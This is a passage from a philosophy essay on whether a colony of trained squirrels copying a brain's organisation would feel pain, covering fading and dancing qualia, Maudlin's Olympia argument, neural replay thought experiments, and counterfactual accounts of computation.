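4. After a trillion or so operations, none of the original matter of his brain remains. Most of the homunculi have put away their devices. They call out the states their neurons would have been in, and keep track by listening to one another. The rest also read and adjust the neurons that carry signals in and out. An opponent says that Fred's mind has gone, but the last operation changed no more than the first.

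If Fred had three days to himself after every operation, the series would take about eight billion years, but the argument doesn't depend on how long it takes.

Squirrels could replace neurons in the same way. Suppose neuron A sends signals to neuron B. When a squirrel replaces A, it needs a lever that stimulates B. Once a second squirrel replaces B, it can watch the first squirrel's flag directly, and we can remove the lever. When squirrels have replaced every neuron, the only lamps and levers left are those at the body's nerves.

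### Fading qualia

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers turns a series like Fred's into an argument for organisational invariance. He mostly uses silicon chips, but says the argument works just as well with homunculi, who can be normal-sized and sit outside the head, connected to it by radio. The argument with squirrels goes as follows.

1. Suppose that the squirrel brain feels nothing, although it has the same organisation as yours.
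2. A series of systems leads from you to the squirrel brain. Each has one more squirrel than the last, and all of them share your organisation.
3. So experience either disappears at a single step or fades over many steps.
4. It is implausible that it disappears at a single step.
5. If it fades, some system in the middle is conscious and rational but badly wrong about what it is experiencing.
6. It is implausible that a conscious, rational system with nothing wrong with its thinking could be so badly wrong.
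7. So the supposition in the first step is probably false.

To defend the fourth step, Chalmers asks what a sudden loss would involve. If the forty-billionth squirrel ended your pain, we could turn the pain off and on by swapping that squirrel and its neuron back and forth. We could also replace the neuron bit by bit, until changing a few molecules ended the pain. No fundamental law we know of has a jump like this. A small push can start an avalanche, but Chalmers replies that in such cases a range of intermediate pushes would have intermediate effects, which would again mean that the pain fades.

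Mogensen thinks the blinking is less strange than it sounds. Some evidence suggests that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. We wouldn't notice the gaps, because we wouldn't be experiencing anything during them. This makes it easier to believe that pain could switch on and off, but it doesn't explain why the forty-billionth squirrel should make the difference.

For the fifth step, Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway along the series and watching a basketball game. Where you would see bright red and yellow uniforms, hear a roaring crowd and have a throbbing headache, Joe sees a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels the mildest twinge. He still says everything you would say about the colours, the noise and the pain. Similarly, a woman with 43 billion of her neurons replaced by squirrels might feel a burn as faint warmth while she screams, asks for ice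 and calls it the worst pain of her life.

When we fall asleep, our experience fades, but our thinking fades too, so a drowsy person doesn't insist that she is wide awake and seeing everything vividly. Some blind patients deny that they are blind, but Chalmers points out that illness has damaged the way they form beliefs, whereas Joe reasons as well as you do. Chalmers concludes that Joe's experiences are probably as rich as yours, and that the finished system's are too.

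Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), described the middle of the series differently. You find yourself going blind and want to cry out, but you hear your own voice calmly reporting a red object. You aren't wrong about your experience, because you know what is happening but can't say so. Chalmers replies that nothing in your brain could hold this knowledge. Your remaining neurons fire just as they would if you could see normally, and Searle surely doesn't think that the chips have the knowledge instead. Searle's description could be right only if beliefs can change completely without any change in how the brain works.

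Chalmers also extends the series beyond the colony. Each homunculus could take over more and more neurons, keeping written records for them, until one homunculus did all the work. With squirrels, the series ends in the single squirrel and its ledger. He thinks this system would also have experiences if the marks on paper preserve the causal organisation, though the squirrel wouldn't be the one having them. Supporters of IIT will take this as a reason to distrust the argument, because they think combining the homunculi's work destroys the physical structure on which experience depends.

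### Why trust the person in the middle?

The argument depends on Joe being roughly right about his experience, if he is conscious at all. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, asks why the people Chalmers wants to persuade should believe that Joe would be right. They are undecided about whether the finished colony feels anything, so they don't already trust it when it says that its hand hurts. They have no better reason to trust a system with one neuron left when it says the same thing. We could extend our trust in your reports through the series towards the colony, or our distrust of the colony's reports back towards you, and Schwitzgebel sees no clear reason to prefer either.

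Chalmers can distinguish Joe from the colony. If the colony feels nothing, nobody is there to be wrong, and he allows that its words might then be mistaken. Joe, however, is conscious and is thinking about an experience he is having. But Schwitzgebel can explain why Joe would still get it wrong. In a simplified picture, one part of the brain does the introspecting by checking the visual areas for a red experience and judging from the signals that come back. If squirrels have replaced the visual areas, the introspecting part gets the same signals as before, so it will still report vivid red even if the red has faded. Introspection is surely messier, but on any account, the processes that produce the report will receive the same signals.

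Block made a similar point in 2023. According to Mogensen, Block argued that something is wrong with Joe, because the processes by which Joe is supposed to detect his own experience are malfunctioning. Chalmers says that these processes work as well as yours because they have the same organisation. Block objected that this begs the question, since the two sides disagree about whether a system with your organisation can fail to detect its own experience. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers's argument needs a better account of introspection, but he thinks something bizarre is happening in Joe's case and wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

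Schwitzgebel's objection weakens the sixth step, though it doesn't show that Joe's experience has faded, and Schwitzgebel has a separate argument for a conclusion like Chalmers's. Someone who thinks that experience may depend on neurons already expects a mixed brain to make this kind of mistake, so she can't find it very surprising. Chalmers is left with the argument that the view on which Joe isn't mistaken is simpler, but she was never sure that nature was simple in this respect.

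### No definite moment

Mogensen offers another reply, which avoids both fading and sudden loss. Suppose an experience is a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that it has to be *brain* activity, just as water has to be H₂O. The pattern stays the same as squirrels replace neurons, and it only becomes less clear that the thing with the pattern is a brain. It certainly is one when only a few neurons have been replaced and certainly isn't when only a few are left, but in between there may be no fact of the matter.

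On this view, it is indeterminate in the middle of the series whether the woman is in agony, but she definitely has no other experience instead. Her agony doesn't turn into faint warmth, for example, because faint warmth would be a different pattern.

Supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness that Mogensen discusses, makes this more precise. On this theory, a vague word has many acceptable boundaries, and a statement is true only if it is true on all of them. Suppose the word "brain" had just three acceptable boundaries, so that a brain stops being a brain at 30, 50 or 70 per cent squirrels.

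| Share of squirrels | Boundary at 30% | Boundary at 50% | Boundary at 70% | "She is in agony" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Brain | Brain | Brain | True |
| 40% | Not a brain | Brain | Brain | Neither; holds on two of three |
| 60% | Not a brain | Not a brain | Brain | Neither; holds on one of three |
| 80% | Not a brain | Not a brain | Not a brain | False |

The squirrel that takes the total past 50 per cent ends the agony on only one of the three boundaries, so it isn't true that this squirrel ended it. The same goes for every other squirrel. With many more boundaries, the statement that she is in agony gradually becomes less true, although she is never in milder pain.

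The theory has the awkward consequence that one of the squirrels ends the agony, since one does wherever the boundary is drawn, but this isn't true of any particular squirrel. Many people will also find it hard to believe that there could be no fact about whether a screaming woman is in agony. The word "brain" can be vague without any apparent problem, but it is less obvious that pain itself can be. Mogensen calls his assumptions plausible but controversial. His argument also requires experience to depend on activity across the whole brain. If a small visual area were enough for seeing red, squirrels could take over that area alone, and the woman would still definitely be conscious but might be wrong about whether she was seeing red.

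Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that Joe might have an experience just like yours but less of it, in the way that there is less pain when fewer people are in pain. Mogensen replies that this leaves open what happens at the end of the series. If the quantity shrinks but the quality always stays the same, the finished system is conscious, whereas if the experience vanishes at the last step, it vanishes suddenly.

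According to Mallah's *The partial brain thought experiment*, consciousness could instead disappear by becoming more and more partial. The woman might lose the sting of the burn but still smell the hot pan as strongly as before. Her experience would not dim overall, but she would still describe a sting she no longer felt. She would then be as wrong as Joe, unless the part of her that still has experiences isn't the part that speaks.

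### A switch between two circuits

Even if the fading argument succeeds, it shows only that the colony feels something, not that tomatoes look red to it. If red gradually gave way to green across the series, no system would be badly wrong about its own experience, because those in the middle would still experience vivid colours and see the differences they claim to see. Chalmers therefore has a separate argument, called dancing qualia, against inverted qualia.

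If we divide the series into tenths, and tomatoes look red to you but green to the colony, then some two systems one-tenth apart must see them in noticeably different ways, because ten unnoticeable changes can't lead from red to green. We can assume for simplicity that you are one of these two systems and that the other, which has 8.6 billion squirrels where you have neurons, sees green. We train an identical group of squirrels as a backup for those neurons, with its own links to the rest of your brain, and install a switch that determines whether your brain uses the neurons or the squirrels.

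You look at a tomato and we flip the switch. You now have the same working parts as the system that sees green, so the tomato should now look green to you. But the rest of your brain receives the same signals it would have received if we hadn't flipped the switch, so you don't flinch, frown or say that something odd has happened. We can flip the switch back and forth while you stare at the tomato, and you will notice nothing. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case, because the change is large and immediate and you are paying full attention.

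Chalmers chooses a tenth because replacing a much larger share might make you a different person, who wouldn't remember seeing red. This leaves a loophole for small inversions. A change from dark red to a slightly darker red, for example, could happen in ten steps too small to notice. He thinks the loophole may be very small, because if colour experience depends mainly on one part of the visual cortex, we can replace that part all at once.

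Speed is another loophole, and it matters more for squirrels than for chips. Squirrels are too slow to take over from neurons, so we would have to slow down the rest of your brain before using the switch. The argument leaves open whether slowing a brain down could change its experience. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed mattered when nothing else did.

He says we could try the experiment in principle, and that the person would report no change and become even more certain that organisation is what counts. But as he points out, we already know what the person will say, so the report wouldn't give someone who thinks the tomato turns green a reason to change her mind.

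Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argued that it isn't absurd for introspection to miss the change if the signals reaching the front of the brain stay the same. One commenter defended Chalmers, saying he accepts that it is logically possible for experience to dance like this and claims only that it would be very strange. Schwitzgebel later compared the case to looking at a red tree through a device that turns its red light green. It would be no surprise if someone with good eyes called the tree green.

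The squirrels might instead replace the part of the brain used for introspection. Schwitzgebel suggests that you would then have no concept or memory that would let you notice the difference. You may already miss small changes, such as a shade of maroon looking slightly different after you blink. A change from red to green is much bigger, but he thinks the explanation could be similar.

Chalmers raises a further worry for anyone who accepts dancing qualia. The molecules in your neurons change all the time while the neurons go on doing the same jobs. If such details can affect experience, your own experience of colour may be changing now without your noticing. He thinks functional organisation is the only principled place to draw the line, but Mogensen's comparison with water suggests another. A glass of water stays water when some molecules evaporate and others replace them. A biological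 theorist can likewise say that neurons may exchange their atoms without affecting experience, as long as they remain neurons. She still has to explain why being a neuron matters, but she needn't worry that this exchange is changing her experience.

In 1995 Chalmers thought the dancing qualia argument was the better one, even against absent qualia. Mogensen reports that Chalmers now prefers the fading qualia argument. Both arguments reach a conclusion about the laws of nature. Chalmers accepts that we can describe Joe and the dancing tomato without contradiction. The arguments also start from the fact that you are conscious, which logic alone doesn't guarantee. So if they work, claim B holds wherever our laws of nature do, but experience might still be something more than organisation.

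### What makes us talk about experience

Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion in *The Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle* by asking why we talk about consciousness. Suppose someone says that flicking a switch will end your consciousness without affecting your brain. Yudkowsky thinks you can ignore her, because you will go on talking about your awareness for the same reasons as before. If awareness was one of those reasons, you still have it.

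A real switch does affect you slightly. If it weighs a gram and is ten metres away, its gravity accelerates you by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres per second squared, which affects you far less than the random movement of molecules in a warm brain does. Yudkowsky therefore states his principle as a claim about what we should expect. If a change hardly affects the causes of our talk about consciousness, we shouldn't expect it to remove consciousness. He claims only that consciousness is among the causes of such talk in humans, not that everything that talks about consciousness has it. A chatbot that repeats people's remarks about their inner lives might not be conscious.

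Applied to the squirrels, the argument has two premises.

1. When you say that your hand hurts, the pain is one of the causes of your words.
2. Replacing your neurons with squirrels leaves the causes of your words in place.
3. So pain is one of the causes of the squirrel brain's words.

The second premise is the doubtful one, and Yudkowsky gives both sides in a dialogue about robot neurons. Albert proposes replacing every neuron in someone's head with a robot one, each between one spike and the next. Bernice says that this would kill her, and that the robots would be a "Zombie Master", something that makes an unconscious body talk as if it were conscious. Charles replies that nothing is being faked, since the robots do just what neurons do. But he thinks the person afterwards would be someone else, because the operation would have replaced the old cause with a new one that also happens to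 be conscious.

Charles is right that the cells that used to move his mouth are gone. The question for Bernice is whether experience belonged to those cells or to the pattern in which they fired. A kettle that whistles over a gas flame will whistle the same way over an electric coil that supplies heat at the same rate. The flame and the heat both caused the first whistle, but of those two, only the heat causes the second. Pain survives in the colony if it is like the heat, but if it is like the flame, the squirrels have replaced it with something else that does the same job.

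Yudkowsky's switch doesn't help us choose, because it changes neither the flame nor the heat. He sides with Albert but leaves his reasons for later essays. His principle is a strong objection to anyone who thinks that experience could vanish while its causes and effects stay the same. But to apply it to the squirrels, we also have to assume that the relevant cause is the pattern of firing, and someone who thinks the cause is biochemical denies that.

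Bernice can also explain why the colony talks so convincingly about pain. Like Block's robot, it is a copy of someone who felt pain, and it says "that hurts" because you would have said it. A recording of a scream also comes from someone in pain, and nobody thinks the recording feels pain. Yudkowsky's argument may show that people wouldn't talk so much about consciousness in a world where nobody had ever been conscious, but the colony was copied from a person in a world where people are conscious.

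But a recording can only repeat what was recorded. If we ask the colony whether the burn feels more like a nettle sting or like touching ice, it will work out an answer, and no trainer has to know that answer beforehand. The colony copies the process that leads you to talk about pain, as well as particular things you said. A colony that came together by chance with the same rules would give the same answers, so its origin isn't essential either.

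These replies show that some process in the colony determines what it says about pain, but not that this process is pain. They therefore aren't independent evidence that the colony feels anything.

### What a silent difference means for self-knowledge

If replacing your neurons with squirrels could change your experience without changing anything you say or do, your knowledge of your own mind would be oddly limited. Your pain could fade while the processes that lead you to judge that your hand hurts ran in the same way. Concentrating harder wouldn't reveal the change, because your attention would work on the same signals.

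A commenter on Mogensen's paper goes further, arguing that introspection responds only to features of how a brain works that its copy shares, so it seems to give the brain no more reason to believe in its own experience than it gives the copy. This is one of the commenter's reasons for leaning towards illusionism, the view that experience, understood as something more than the brain's functions, is an illusion. Most people who think the colony feels nothing are much surer of their own pain than this argument would justify, so they need another explanation of how they know they are in pain.

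Believers in silent differences might say that introspection is reliable in normal conditions. In an ordinary brain, signals about pain come from real pain, just as green light from a garden usually comes from green trees, and you can know that a tree is green even though a device could have fooled you. This is a respectable view of knowledge, but if you suspect a device in the garden, you can walk round it and look at the tree. You can't check your introspection in the same way to see whether the pain is really there, so a believer who began to doubt hers would have to ask a surgeon what was in her skull.

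They might also say that we know pain directly, because the pain itself is part of our awareness of it. The woman with squirrels for neurons would then lack something you have. But she would scream and reason just as you do. If we asked how she knew she was in pain, she would say she knew it directly, and she would defend this view in the same words you would.

Suppose surgeons replaced half of your neurons while you slept last night. You would wake up with no sense that anything had changed, whichever theory is true. A functionalist holds that your experiences would be the same as before. Someone who believes in silent differences has to allow that your experience of the morning light might have faded, even though you would still judge the light to be as bright as ever.

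## Whether parts that never act can matter to experience

We can also change the colony without changing anything that happens in it. During any given minute, some squirrels never raise their flags. Suppose we send them home for that minute, and their neighbours treat an empty post as a lowered flag. Every other flag still goes up and down as before, and the hand jerks back from the pan at the same moment. But removing those squirrels changes how the colony would have responded if the pan had been cold.

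The three squirrels from earlier show this on a small scale. Y raises its flag only when it sees both X's and Z's flags up. If only X's flag is up at the start, X and Z take turns forever and Y never moves. X and Z still take turns if Y is removed. But if a child then lifts X's flag while Z's is up, Y isn't there to raise its flag. If Y's flag worked the lever for "ow", the colony could no longer say "ow".

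It is hard to see how sending Y home could change what the colony feels if X and Z carry on as before. Yet computational functionalists such as Chalmers need facts about what would have happened if circumstances had been different to distinguish the colony from a film of it.

Someone might object that a neuron is still doing something when it stays quiet. A resting neuron maintains a voltage and receives signals, and a squirrel on duty watches its neighbours. Y is therefore an imperfect example of an idle part, and a machine whose idle parts don't move at all would be a better one.

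### Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, describes such a machine and uses it to argue that three claims can't all be true.

1. **Sufficiency:** for any conscious state, such as a toothache, there is a program and a series of steps such that any machine running the program through those steps has that state while it does so.
2. **Necessity:** a system has a conscious state only if we can correctly describe it as performing a nontrivial computation.
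3. **Supervenience:** what a system experiences during a period depends entirely on its physical activity during that period.

The computational theory of consciousness consists of a sufficiency claim and a necessity claim. Maudlin supports supervenience by pointing out that stimulating part of the brain can cause a pain at the time of the stimulation. If supervenience is true, placing an inert object near a system can't create or remove an experience if the object doesn't affect the system.

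Unlike Searle, Maudlin gives no weight to the feeling that water pipes or old beer cans couldn't be conscious. He asks how little a machine could do and still count as running the program. His example is a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one at a time. For each combination of internal state and symbol, its table specifies what to write, where to move and which state to enter next. Maudlin supposes that running a program π on a tape τ produces a toothache, then builds his lazy machine as follows.

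1. Start with Klara, a clockwork machine that runs π. Her tape is a row of water troughs, with a full trough for 1 and an empty one for 0.
2. Run Klara on τ, note which troughs she visits, and rearrange the row in the order of her visits. If she returns to a trough, build a second one and join the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same symbol.
3. Build an arm that travels along the row once, filling or emptying each trough exactly as Klara did. The arm ignores what the troughs contain. At most, it computes a constant function, so by necessity it has no toothache.
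4. Put a float in each trough and latch it at the level the water will have when the arm arrives on τ. The arm releases the latch as it passes. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays still.
5. Beside each trough, place a copy of Klara in the state she would have reached by then, with a wooden block jamming her gears. A chain connects the block to the float. If the water is at the wrong level, the float moves and pulls out the block, and that Klara takes over from the arm.

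Maudlin calls the whole assembly Olympia. A run of 1,000 steps needs 1,001 Klaras, one for each step and one to continue after the last. Olympia counts as in a given state if a running Klara is in that state, or if the arm is passing the trough where Klara would have been in that state. On this definition, Olympia follows the entire table for π, including the lines that a run on τ never uses. By sufficiency, Olympia has a toothache when she runs on τ.

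But no Klara moves during that run. The chains hang slack and the gears don't touch. Only the arm acts, just as it would without the Klaras, and the arm alone has no toothache. By supervenience, adding the Klaras can't give it one. So at least one of the three claims is false. Maudlin thinks a computationalist can't give up sufficiency, and that giving up necessity would leave little of the theory, so he concentrates on defending supervenience.

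Removing a thousand clockwork machines might seem bound to change something physical, so he also considers much smaller changes. Suppose a thin strip of metal hangs between the gears of each jammed Klara without touching them. If a float pulled out the wooden block, the gears would now catch on the metal. Olympia therefore no longer follows π, and a computationalist has to say that the toothache has gone. Or suppose the chains slowly rust while Olympia runs on τ again and again. On this view, the toothaches stop once the chains are too weak to pull out the blocks, though the moving parts have not changed.

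A computationalist could reply that a difference in what would have happened is itself a difference in physical activity. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball table. Removing pins that the ball never touches changes where it would have gone after a different push, but a ball released in the same way still takes the same path, and a physicist would explain that path exactly as before.

He then applies the point to brains. Suppose we record the activity of every neuron in a woman's brain, cut a connection that played no part in that activity, and record again. The two recordings match perfectly. We would infer that she had the same experience both times, but a computationalist must allow that she may have been unconscious the second time. This example is weaker than Olympia, because cutting one connection leaves nearly all of the brain's computation in place, so a computationalist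 can say that the experience didn't depend on the missing piece. In Olympia's case, the strips of metal disable everything except the arm.

### Squirrels with a script

To build Olympia out of squirrels, we record how every flag in the colony moves during the minute when the finger touches the pan. Then we give each squirrel a card listing when to raise and lower its flag. The squirrels, which now correspond to Maudlin's arm, follow their cards and no longer watch their neighbours. If the same lamps light at the same times again, all the flags move as before and the mouth says "ow".

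Now we add inspectors, who check the lamps and flags against the record. If anything differs, an inspector blows a whistle, the scripted squirrels stop, and a trained colony sleeping nearby, with its flags already set for that moment, wakes and takes over. At a thousand moments a second, we need 60,000 sleeping colonies for the minute, or about 5 × 10¹⁵ squirrels. The system would then respond to any pattern of lamps as the original colony would, unless we plugged the sleepers' ears with wax. In the actual run, the lamps and flags match the record throughout, so no inspector blows a whistle and the sleepers never wake.

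The version with sleepers is awkward for claim B. If we count each scripted squirrel, together with all the sleepers who could replace it, as the part that corresponds to one neuron, this version seems to meet Chalmers's conditions, so claim B implies that it feels the burn. Claim B leaves open whether the version with wax does, because two systems with different structures might still share an experience. But anyone who believes claim B because they think structure produces experience should expect the wax to matter.

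### Playing a brain back

Zuboff's "The Story of a Brain" (1981) describes neurons that keep firing while their connections disappear. As Maudlin recounts it, the connections are first stretched and then replaced by devices called impulse cartridges, which stimulate each neuron at the moment its neighbours would have. The neurons end up scattered across the universe. If experience depends only on which neurons fire and when, this scattered collection should have an experience.

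Maudlin thinks a computationalist can easily answer Zuboff. In the original brain, neuron B would not have fired if neuron A hadn't. With the cartridges in place, B fires regardless of what A does, so the neurons no longer carry out the same program. The scripted squirrels fail to carry it out for the same reason. Olympia is harder to dismiss because its idle machinery restores the missing counterfactuals.

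In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), Gidon, Aru and Larkum turn Zuboff's story into a thought experiment that extends existing laboratory methods. A woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while equipment records every neuron in her brain. The experiment then has three steps.

1. A device called a voltage clamp forces each neuron to repeat its recorded activity. She presses the button again, because the recording also drives her motor neurons.
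2. Light-sensitive proteins block every synapse, so that no neuron can affect another. The clamps still make them all fire on time.
3. Surgeons cut out the visual cortex, and eventually separate all the neurons, while the replay continues.

At each step, the question is whether she sees green. Anyone who says yes at the first step has trouble saying no later, because the clamps had already overridden the synapses before the light blocked them. For scripted squirrels, the later steps are like putting up screens between the posts and then sending each squirrel to a different country with its card. The squirrels don't need to be near their neighbours because they aren't watching them.

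Gidon and colleagues argue that several theories of consciousness give no reason, at any step, to think she has lost consciousness. Even recurrent processing theory gives none if feedback matters only because it makes certain neurons fire, since the clamps can do that too. Theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field can give a reason once the surgeons start moving tissue. IIT implies that she loses consciousness at the first step, because the neurons no longer affect one another.

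If we replayed the activity of every cell in a stomach or a heart, the stomach would still digest food and the heart would still pump blood. Gidon and colleagues ask why a brain should be different. One answer is that digestion and pumping are effects on food and blood, which the replay still produces. But if experience consists in how neurons affect one another, the replay removes those interactions and therefore the experience. The comparison doesn't count against someone who already holds this view, but it shows that they need a reason for it.

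The neuroscientist Anna Schapiro polled Twitter users on a similar series of steps, in which the recording is made while you wave to yourself in a mirror. *How much can we change the causality of the brain and keep consciousness?* reports that 70 per cent thought you would still see yourself waving during the replay, but only 28 per cent thought so once the synapses were blocked. The figure was 24 per cent with the neurons in different laboratories, and 11 per cent if a mix-up over time zones also put the firing out of order. The largest drop came when the synapses were blocked, even though this doesn't change the firing. Perhaps many respondents imagined that the synapses were still helping to cause the firing during the first replay. The blog post holds that consciousness is lost when the synapses are blocked, partly because you would remember nothing afterwards, but you could have an experience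 and not remember it.

### A clamp with nothing to do

In the 2022 experiment, the replay drives the neurons' activity. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) found a way to remove the counterfactuals without driving the neurons. They simulated a tiny visual system with two input nodes and five neurons in a ring, each receiving signals from the three before it. Green light switched on both nodes and all five neurons fired, while red or blue light switched on only one node and only one neuron fired.

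They recorded the neurons' voltages under green light and replayed them with a simulated clamp. The clamp compares each neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current only to correct a difference. When they showed the system red light during the green replay, all five neurons fired as if the light were green. The clamp supplied the input that one neuron was missing and injected no current into the neuron whose input had arrived. When they showed it green light during the green replay, the clamp injected no current, and the neurons made one another fire just as they would have with the clamp off. But with the clamp on, they would have fired in the same pattern whatever the light.

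Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser". If seeing green depends on a computation that distinguishes green from other colours, switching on the clamp destroys that computation, and perhaps the experience, without affecting the neurons.

For the squirrels, we can put a trainer with a copy of the record behind each animal. The squirrels watch their neighbours and respond to them as usual. If a squirrel were about to depart from the record, its trainer would grab its paw, but in this minute none does, so the trainers never act.

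The simulation shows that a correcting device can be on and have nothing to correct. It isn't evidence about experience, since no one has to believe that five simulated neurons see green, and readers of the paper are free to substitute any computation they prefer. Living neurons are noisy, and according to the paper, a clamp on a real brain would have to keep cancelling new noise and restoring the recorded noise. It would therefore hardly ever be idle. The paradox in its pure form needs a system without noise, such as a computer or very reliable squirrels.

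Mark Muhlestein's *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* also discusses Maudlin's blocked and rusty Klaras, and reaches a similar conclusion using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. Patterns on the grid can work as a computer. Muhlestein imagines running a scan of a friend's brain on a physical grid whose cells signal to one another with light. He then imagines running it again while projecting a recording of the first run onto the same cells. Each cell does what its neighbours would have made it do anyway, but the projected light means it couldn't do anything else. Muhlestein finds it incredible that this extra light could end the friend's experience, and concludes that computation isn't enough for consciousness.

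His projector does slightly more than an idle clamp, because it shines on every cell and so gives each one a second cause. Someone who thinks the cells must drive one another could worry about which cause produces a cell's activity. That worry doesn't arise with the clamp or the trainers.

### What happens and what would have happened

All the flags move identically in the arrangements below, for the whole minute.

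| Arrangement | What moves the flags | Would it respond properly to other lamps? |
|---|---|---|
| Original colony | Squirrels responding to their neighbours | Yes |
| Colony with trainers | Squirrels responding to their neighbours | No |
| Scripted squirrels | Cards | No |
| Scripted squirrels with sleepers | Cards | Yes |
| The same, with wax in the sleepers' ears | Cards | No |

If experience depends on how the system would respond to other inputs, the original colony and the scripted squirrels with sleepers can feel the burn, and the other three can't. If it depends on what actually moves the flags, the original colony and the one with trainers can feel it. If only the movement of the flags matters, all five feel it or none does.

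A theorist can accept that idle parts matter. Gidon and colleagues point out that IIT already implies this, because Φ depends on everything a system could do. A brain in which every neuron is silent can have a high Φ, and a clamp that never acts can lower it. This is consistent with IIT, but it means that we could end the colony's pain for a minute by putting wax in the ears of squirrels in a distant barn who would have been asleep for that minute, even though the colony's mouth would go on screaming. The implication may be harder to accept for a person. If surgeons could make the unused neurons of a woman in agony vanish for one minute, few of us would expect her to feel any better.

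It is easier to accept that idle parts matter to abilities than to experience. Whether someone understands Portuguese plausibly depends on how she would answer questions nobody asks. Maudlin grants that intelligence and understanding look more like dispositions than toothaches do, but he doesn't think this saves a computational theory of them. On such a theory, Olympia would solve a problem intelligently with the strips of metal out of the way and stupidly with them in place, even though the same arm would make the same movements.

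### Doing without the counterfactuals

The opposite view is that only actual events matter. The trainers then make no difference, and neither does sending idle squirrels home. Harry Frankfurt took a similar view of moral responsibility in 1969. He imagined a man, Jones, who decides to do something wrong, unaware that a device in his brain would have made him do it if he had wavered. Frankfurt held Jones responsible because the device never acts.

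If a matching sequence of states is enough for experience, then almost everything has experiences, and even the rock in Putnam's argument could have a headache like yours. *Computation in Context* (2024) describes how most philosophers avoid such results by adding a constraint on what counts as implementation, and the counterfactual constraint is among the most prominent. Someone who rejects that constraint needs another one. The obvious choice is to require that the states actually cause one another in the right pattern, which would exclude the scripted squirrels.

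This may still count too many things as having experiences. Even if every neuron in a brain fired a thousand times a second, there would be fewer than 10¹⁴ firings in a second, while a litre of water contains about 10²⁶ atoms, all pushing on their neighbours. Some selection of those pushes might match the pattern of influence in your brain when you are burned. Nobody has shown that one would, and a good match may be very rare, since each atom is also pushed by others outside the selection. But whether the water suffers would still depend on whether such a match happened to occur.

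Appealing to causation may also bring the counterfactuals back. On one well-known account, saying that P's flag caused S's means roughly that S's flag wouldn't have gone up if P's hadn't. But with a trainer ready to lift S's paw, S's flag would have gone up anyway. We can still insist that P's flag caused it, because S saw the flag and responded. Gidon and colleagues rely on this kind of mechanistic idea of causation. Anyone who does so has to explain what a mechanism is without mentioning what it would have done in other circumstances.

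### Klein and Barnes on what the active parts do

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to keep computation without the idle machinery. He sees the problem as being that consciousness depends on activity while computation depends on structure. He therefore ties implementation to the dispositions of the material that does the computing, so that the activity of computing consists entirely in changes to that material's intrinsic properties.

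A glass wrapped in padding is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if we dropped it. Similarly, a trained squirrel is still disposed to raise its flag when it sees two other flags up, even if a trainer would stop it. If we apply Klein's idea to the colony, the trainers make no difference to experience. The scripted squirrels lack the right dispositions, and a sleeping colony in a barn can't supply them. Sending Y home also makes no difference, because X would still respond to Y's flag if Y were there.

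I think this looks like the wrong place to stop only if we look inside a squirrel. Suppose X's disposition to respond to Y depends on a few cells in X's brain, which stay quiet throughout the minute because Y never raises its flag. If those cells die, X loses the disposition, but nothing else in the colony changes. If the loss of those cells matters to what the colony feels, the problem of idle parts returns on a smaller scale. Otherwise, only the dispositions X exercises count, and we need a way to say which those are, since X can raise its flag in response to Z whether or not it would also have responded to Y.

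Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that Olympia doesn't compute when she runs on τ. In a genuine computation, the input must be an active cause of what the machine does. The water in the troughs doesn't cause the arm to do anything, because the arm would fill and empty the troughs in the same way whatever they held. On this view, Olympia has the right table but the wrong causal history, so a computationalist needn't say she has a toothache. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, defends the computational theory on related grounds and argues that Maudlin misconceives the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations.

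Barnes's condition gives a good reason to exclude the scripted squirrels with sleepers, since the lamps don't cause their flags to move. It also changes the computational theory, because following the right table is no longer sufficient. The table must also be at work in the right way. The condition doesn't settle the case of the trainers, where the lamps do cause the flags to move, but the colony would have moved them in the same way if the lamps had been different. If Barnes's condition is added to the usual counterfactual one, the idle trainers still end the computation. If it replaces the counterfactual one, they don't, but then the theory relies on actual causes where it was supposed to rely on the table.

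### Giving up computation and keeping causes

Maudlin concludes that running a program isn't enough for consciousness. Klein's later chapter, *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, stresses that this conclusion doesn't rest on Putnam's claim that everything, even a rock, runs every program. Maudlin assumes that counterfactual conditions do rule out the rock, and still finds a problem with the computational theory.

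Maudlin's argument doesn't rule out consciousness in the original squirrel brain. He says his argument leaves open that a brain made of silicon or water pipes may be conscious, because its parts really do send one another signals. Squirrels who watch one another's flags do too. Maudlin also thinks functionalists should welcome his result, since they want the right causal process behind behaviour, and Olympia's jammed Klaras aren't part of any process. *Consciousness, Computation, and Cognition* allows for such a view by distinguishing computational functions, such as finding square roots, from functions that consist in a particular physical effect, such as letting fuel into an engine's pistons. Given this distinction, experience could depend on causal roles without depending on computation.

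Gidon and colleagues suggest moving further from computation, to what they call natural counterfactuals, which are facts about how living tissue would respond to changes such as warming or a shift in acidity. These changes affect a brain differently from a computer that performs the same calculation. They think these facts may matter to experience, and that nobody can erase them without altering the tissue or its dynamics. Their own clamp makes this doubtful. If warmth would have changed a neuron's voltage, the clamp would have corrected that too, and again it does nothing unless the change occurs. Gidon and colleagues could answer that the neuron keeps its natural disposition while the clamp stands ready to override it, but a computational functionalist can say the same of a squirrel and its trainer.

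## The squirrels' own minds

A squirrel may feel cold, bored or hungry even if its flag stays down for the whole minute. Water pipes and silicon chips presumably never feel this way. Squirrels are mammals with brains built on the same plan as ours, and most people who think any animals have experiences would include them. The squirrels' feelings never affect their flags, but may still make a difference to which experiences the system contains.

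### Two claims about the same swap

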